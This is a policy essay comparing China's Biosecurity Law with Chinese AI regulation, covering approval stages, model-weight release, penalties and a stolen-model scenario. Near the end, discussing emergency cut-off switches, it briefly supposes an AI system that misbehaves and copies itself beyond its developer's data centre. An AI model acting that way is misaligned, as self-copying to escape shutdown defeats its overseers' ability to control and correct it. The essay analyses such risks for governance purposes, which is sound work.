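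The regulator could combine thresholds and tests through staged approval, which the pathogen lists already use in a way. Tsinghua University's list bases the required laboratory level on both the virus and the operation. Growing Ebola requires level 4, handling infectious samples without growing the virus level 3, and handling inactivated material level 2. An AI law could require separate approvals for training a model, using it inside the company, offering access through the company's servers and releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and allow others to run it). The Model Law's limited permits would provide a legal basis for these stages, though the draft doesn't set out the stages.

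Releasing a model's weights should face the strictest check because nobody can reliably reverse it. When a laboratory experiments on a highly pathogenic organism without approval, officials can make it destroy the material or hand it over to a preservation institution. If the AI Office withdrew a company's permit after the weights were published, copies would remain on other people's computers. Pathogens also copy themselves, but keeping and using them takes laboratory skills and facilities, while anyone with enough computing power can run released weights. The Scholars' Draft makes a serious mistake by exempting free and open-source AI.

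### AI tools for biological design

The Biosecurity Law may already apply directly to some AI tools for biological design, which learn from biological data and propose new proteins or genetic sequences. Article 85 defines biotechnology research, development and application as scientific and technical work that involves recognising, transforming, synthesising or using living things. A laboratory that uses a design tool to plan changes to a virus and then makes them is clearly doing such work, and needs the same approvals as it would without AI.

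It is less clear whether the law covers a software company that trains the tool but never handles an organism. It might, because "recognising" living things could include learning patterns in their genomes, and designing a protein is a step towards making one. But much of the law is written for physical material. Article 39's purchase controls cover important equipment and special "biological factors", which Article 85 defines as organisms, toxins and other bioactive substances. Model weights are not biological factors, and they would be hard to classify as equipment.

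The ministries have a clearer route through the lists. Under Article 62, they must list technology, organisms and equipment that someone could use for bioterrorism or biological weapons. They could add a dangerous design tool without amending the law, and would then have to monitor its import, export and transfer under Article 63. To require approval or record-filing before a company trained such a tool, they would probably also have to classify the training as high-risk or medium-risk research under Article 36.

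The law's rules on human genetic resources also cover genetic data, so some developers may come under the law sooner because of their training data. Under Article 57, anyone who gives a foreign organisation access to such data from China must report to the health authority in advance and submit a copy of the data. A Chinese company that shared patients' genomes with a foreign partner to train a design tool would have to comply even if the tool was harmless.

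The law is much less likely to cover the general-purpose model in the example. Its biological knowledge would be a by-product of broad training, which few people would call biotechnology research. Article 61 bans helping others to acquire biological weapons "in any way", but it creates no approval process for models that might make such help possible. China would need a separate rule, in an AI law or elsewhere, to require approval before a company trained such a model.

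## Monitoring, emergency response and liability

Approval doesn't prevent every accident, so the Biosecurity Law also has rules for work that is under way and work that has gone wrong. Most of these rules are in Chapter II. In China Daily's English text, the law assigns each step to a different set of bodies.

| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | The national coordination mechanism and its office; similar bodies in the provinces | Assess the situation and press departments to act |
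| Monitoring | Health, agriculture, forestry, customs and environment authorities | Run the networks that feed the national alert system |
| Risk assessment | The mechanism at regular intervals; departments when they detect a possible risk | Investigate and take preventive measures |
| Information | Departments; members of the mechanism for major incidents | Share data on a national platform and inform the public |
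| Emergency response | State Council departments; local governments from county level up; the armed forces on military orders | Make plans, hold drills, respond and rebuild |
| Tracing | The national mechanism | Look for the source of a major or unexplained incident |
| Inspection and penalties | Mostly departments from county level up | Enter sites, copy records, seize equipment, punish violations |

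The coordination mechanism has less power than its position suggests. It can press a ministry to act, but Chapter II gives it no power to fine or close a laboratory. Its office and the provincial bodies were late additions. According to the legislative reports that the NPC Standing Committee published with the law, they were added after requests for clearer local responsibility and more support for the mechanism.

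Monitoring depends largely on people noticing illness. Disease-control institutions must actively look for outbreaks, and hospitals must promptly report infectious diseases and unexplained clusters of cases. Nobody may hide, falsify or delay a report. However, Article 17 bans spreading false biosecurity information and leaves announcements of major incidents to the mechanism's members. A doctor who warns the public before officials have confirmed an outbreak may therefore be taking a legal risk.

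### Fines, bans and dismissals

Legislators increased the penalties in every round of revision. In the last days before adoption, they added personal fines for managers responsible for banned biotechnology work. The main penalties are now as follows.

| Violation | Penalty for the violator | Penalty for responsible individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Banned biotechnology work (Art. 74) | 1–10 million yuan, or 10–20 times illegal gains of 1 million or more | 100,000–200,000 yuan; ban from such work for ten years to life |
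| Breaking research safety rules (Art. 75) | Up to 200,000 yuan; 200,000–2 million after a refusal to correct or serious consequences | None specified |
| Dangerous pathogen work without approval, or in a laboratory of too low a grade (Art. 76) | Warning; loss of the pathogens | Removal or dismissal if serious consequences follow |
| Not registering listed equipment or agents; private pathogen work (Art. 78) | Up to 1 million yuan | None specified |
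| Collecting human genetic resources without approval (Art. 79) | 500,000–5 million yuan, or 5–10 times illegal gains above 1 million | Ban of five years in serious cases |
| Foreign collection or export of these resources (Art. 80) | 1–10 million yuan, or 10–20 times illegal gains of 1 million or more | None specified |

The second fine in Article 75 is wrong in China Daily's English text, which repeats the lower range. The figures above follow the Chinese.

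These fines don't match the dangers well. Under Article 76, a laboratory that experiments on a highly pathogenic virus without approval faces a warning but no fine, unless the work also counts as banned, while one that fails to register a listed machine could face a fine of up to a million yuan.

The first draft also had its own criminal penalties, because its sponsors thought the Criminal Law did not cover some new biological crimes. The Constitution and Law Committee removed them to keep criminal law in one place, and left new offences to an amendment to the Criminal Law then in preparation. The final text provides only that violators bear criminal liability if they commit a crime and civil liability if they cause harm.

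### The AI rules that exist or are proposed

China added Article 20, on AI, to its Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025. Under the article, the state will support AI research, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. As AI Safety in China points out, the article belongs to a chapter on support and promotion and creates no binding duties for developers. It also gives officials no new way to act on AI risk.

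The emergency guidelines that the standards body TC260 released a month earlier are more practical. They cover harmful content, data incidents such as leaks and poisoning, and cyberattacks such as tampering with a model. Companies grade incidents on a four-level scale based on the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the harm to society. They should also prepare response teams and drills, monitor their systems, contain incidents by suspending a service or retraining a model, and report significant incidents to regulators. According to the newsletter, the guidelines mention AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and don't address other dangerous misuse or loss of control.

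The Scholars' Draft by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to the Biosecurity Law's sequence. Developers and providers must report major incidents promptly (Article 43), and those responsible for critical AI must have an emergency plan (Article 56). Officials run a warning system, grade incidents and organise drills. They can also inspect sites and, with their department head's approval, seize equipment.

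The draft sets tougher financial consequences than the Biosecurity Law. In serious cases, managers can be liable for up to a million yuan, in addition to the turnover-based fines on companies. If critical AI causes damage, the provider must pay unless it proves it was not at fault, and a court can award punitive damages against anyone who knowingly ignored a significant safety risk.

Article 93 could undo much of this. A company may have its administrative penalties reduced or cancelled if it has an effective compliance system, cooperates and corrects its mistakes. Developers and providers that admit guilt may also get relief from criminal penalties. Some leniency makes sense because it encourages companies to cooperate, but the article makes no exception for catastrophic harm.

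### An escaped virus and a stolen model

Suppose a technician at a high-level laboratory catches a dangerous virus at work and carries it home. In the same week, an intruder copies the weights of a company's unreleased AI model, which is unusually good at helping people make pathogens.

If a laboratory notices that a technician has been infected, Article 50 of the Biosecurity Law requires it to follow its emergency plan and report the leak. If it doesn't notice, the technician's family may fall ill, and a hospital will have to report the cluster. The theft of an AI model is harder to detect because the company still has its own copy and its services run normally. The only sign may be an entry in an access log. The Scholars' Draft requires developers to keep logs and monitor possible attacks in real time, which is probably the best chance of catching the theft.

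The company must then decide whether the theft is a reportable incident. Under the TC260 guidelines it could treat the theft as a data leak or a cyberattack, but the theft might get a low grade because it hasn't interrupted any service or caused visible harm. The Scholars' Draft leaves the reporting rules for "major" incidents to the ministries. The company could also argue that an unreleased model is scientific research, which the draft exempts altogether. An AI law could close both gaps by making any theft of dangerous weights a major incident, regardless of the harm so far.

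Local officials can isolate the technician, trace contacts and restrict movement, while the health authorities issue warnings. The province should be better prepared than most, because Article 51 requires provinces with pathogen laboratories to strengthen their medical resources. These measures can fail, as they did with COVID-19, but officials have some chance of finding the people they need to reach.

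Officials can no longer contain a stolen model once the thief has a copy on a machine they can't find or reach. Article 56 of the Scholars' Draft allows the company to interrupt its system, but that would shut down only the company's copy. Police could seize the thief's computer if it were in China and they knew where it was. They could do little about a copy already on a server abroad, and customs officers can't stop a file at the border. Cloud companies could look for customers running the model, but a thief with enough hardware wouldn't need a cloud company.

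A prompt report would still be very useful, because officials could warn the health authorities, companies that make synthetic DNA and other governments about what the model can do. The emergency plan for a stolen model should therefore focus on protecting its likely targets, and the strictest controls should come before any theft. Article 49 of the Biosecurity Law, in China Daily's text, has useful examples of such controls. Police supervise the security of high-level laboratories, and the laboratory's director must approve everyone who enters.

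Tracing the virus is difficult but possible. Investigators can compare its genetic sequence with the laboratory's stocks and interview the first patients, although the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows that an investigation can end without an agreed answer. Logs may lead investigators to the first server that received the stolen model's weights. After that, they mostly depend on the thief offering the model to others, and further training could disguise it. If someone used the model privately to design a pathogen, the pathogen would carry no mark of it, so investigators might trace the outbreak to a laboratory without learning that AI had helped.

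Both cases also expose gaps in liability. Article 48 makes the laboratory's director and the head of its parent institution responsible for biosecurity, but the penalty chapter sets no specific punishment for a leak or for failing to report one. Officials would have to use the general fine for breaking research safety rules or, under Article 83, look for a penalty in another law. It is also hard to prove who caused an outbreak. Jiang Tao, a law professor at Nanjing Normal University, proposes in *生物刑法之预防性扩张的教义学路径* that criminal courts accept epidemiological causation, which relies on patterns across many cases when nobody can show the exact mechanism.

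That approach would be less useful for the stolen model, because a single attack has no pattern. The Scholars' Draft would help victims by making the company prove that it was not at fault, but victims would first have to show that the model contributed to their injuries.

### How the Biosecurity Law has worked

Early foreign commentary was sceptical. Pandora Report's *Assessing China's New Biosafety Law* (2021) compared the law to a US government strategy, in that it states broad principles that ministries would have to turn into rules. Haynes (2021) made a similar complaint in *China's New Biosecurity Law Gives Limited Insight into Government Priorities*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. He found little on implementation or enforcement, no clear laboratory safety procedures and no central oversight of the sanctions, which different bodies impose.

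The complaint about laboratory procedures is partly unfair, because the State Council's 2004 laboratory regulation already covered the management of laboratories, and technical standards supplied more detail. Haynes had better reason to doubt that the law's general provisions would have prevented the crises that prompted it. China had rebuilt its disease warning system after the SARS epidemic of 2002–2003, but the system didn't work as expected in the first days of COVID-19. A reporting duty is of little use if the people who must report are afraid to, or if officials don't act on the reports.

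When the Constitution and Law Committee left details to later rules in October 2020, it also urged the State Council and its departments to issue them as soon as possible. Several of the main ones took years:

- The science ministry's *人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则* (2023) set detailed rules on human genetic resources and told the ministry and provincial authorities to assign enforcement staff.
- In April 2025 the legislature revised the infectious diseases law, partly to deal better with diseases of unknown origin, as Cao (2025), in *Revised infectious disease law strengthens public health system*, reports. A new law on public health emergencies followed the same year, according to INP-WealthPk's *China strengthens public health, food safety and emergency response laws* (2026).
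- The National Health Commission's *人间传染的高致病性病原微生物实验活动审批管理办法* (2025) set out who approves experiments on highly pathogenic organisms. It took effect in July 2025, more than four years after the Biosecurity Law.
- The State Council's *生物医学新技术临床研究和临床转化应用管理条例* (2025), in force since May 2026, regulates clinical research on new biomedical technologies.

Some of this has reached ordinary inspectors. In November 2025, Shandong's health commission issued guidance on on-site inspections of level 1 and level 2 laboratories. But an important gap may remain in biotechnology research outside pathogen laboratories. *Advances in Synthetic Biology and Biosafety Governance* reports that the science ministry drafted a general regulation on research safety after a Chinese scientist created gene-edited babies in 2018. It is unclear whether the government adopted it.

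Later assessments are mixed. *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology* credits the pandemic and the law with a move from scattered, passive rules to active control of the whole chain of risk. But the system still has many rules. In *Towards Better Governance on Biosafety and Biosecurity*, Xue and Shang (2022) examined 89 Chinese laws, rules and guidelines and found that 28 dealt with medical biotechnology. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are still concerned about fragmentation. In *China's biosafety/biosecurity governance*, they discuss how to design the system as a whole and draw on research about coordinating government "silos".

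Chinese specialists have found weaknesses in the regulation of laboratory work. Zhao Tianyu and Zhu Min (2023), who work at a government biotechnology centre, identified problems with supervision, grading, standards, training and the responsibility of the institutions that run high-level laboratories in *我国高等级病原微生物实验室管理政策制度现状与展望*. Huo, Wang and Li (2025), in *现代病原微生物技术发展中的生物安全法律规制问题研究*, concluded that even the amended law lagged behind gene editing and synthetic biology.

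These assessments mostly concern the rules, so they are little help in judging whether accidents have become rarer or how often officials have used the larger fines.

### Weng Chunlu's argument about responsibility

Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, argues that systems like these can fail because ordinary risk control looks at how a danger develops and what harm it might do, but pays too little attention to the people and organisations that create it. He gives biosecurity, data security and cybersecurity as examples. If the responsibility placed on biotechnology researchers, data handlers or network operators is too light or isn't enforced, he says, the system becomes merely declaratory (仅具宣示性意义). Weng uses biosecurity as a warning, and doesn't mention the Biosecurity Law or propose it as a model for AI.

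The argument is plausible, but Weng offers no enforcement figures or cases to support it. The Biosecurity Law only partly fits it. A warning for unapproved pathogen work is very light, while a lifetime ban from biotechnology could end a scientist's career. For a large AI company, even the maximum fixed fine of 10 million yuan would be small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

For AI, Weng wants independent auditors to examine systems with standard tools that can follow each step of a decision. He would also require records that trace data from collection to deletion. Audits could find weak security before a thief exploits it, but the tools he describes are well beyond those auditors have for today's large models. Data records would help explain a model's errors, though they wouldn't show where a stolen copy of the model had gone.

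Another proposal would grade systems by ability. Models that can write code on their own would count as high-risk and undergo monthly audits, and robot makers would pay a deposit proportional to the greatest damage their machines could do. The coding test is already too broad, since most leading models would meet it. The deposit is a better idea because the money would be set aside before an accident, and regulators could extend it to models. But no company could deposit enough to cover an engineered epidemic, and any estimate of the greatest possible damage would be largely guesswork.

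Weng's emergency measures include a physical cut-off, separate from the software, that works like a circuit breaker. It could stop a system misbehaving in its developer's own data centre, provided that the system hadn't copied itself elsewhere, but it would do nothing about stolen weights. He also proposes a global freeze, under which any region that detected an extreme risk could force similar systems everywhere to disable certain functions until they passed a safety assessment. Thieves would ignore the order, and governments would need to agree on who could issue it. Otherwise, one country could use a doubtful alarm to switch off a rival's AI.

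Weng's harshest remedy is lifetime liability for development teams whose systems behave in extremely dangerous ways. It would give developers a strong reason to think about safety early. But Weng observes that punishment can't undo a catastrophe, and that many small errors can combine to cause an AI accident, which makes it hard to identify one responsible party. Lifetime liability could also make a stolen model more dangerous, because engineers who feared ruin would be tempted to hide the theft during the hours when a warning would be most useful. An AI law could reduce that temptation by punishing concealment much more severely than an incident the company reports at once.
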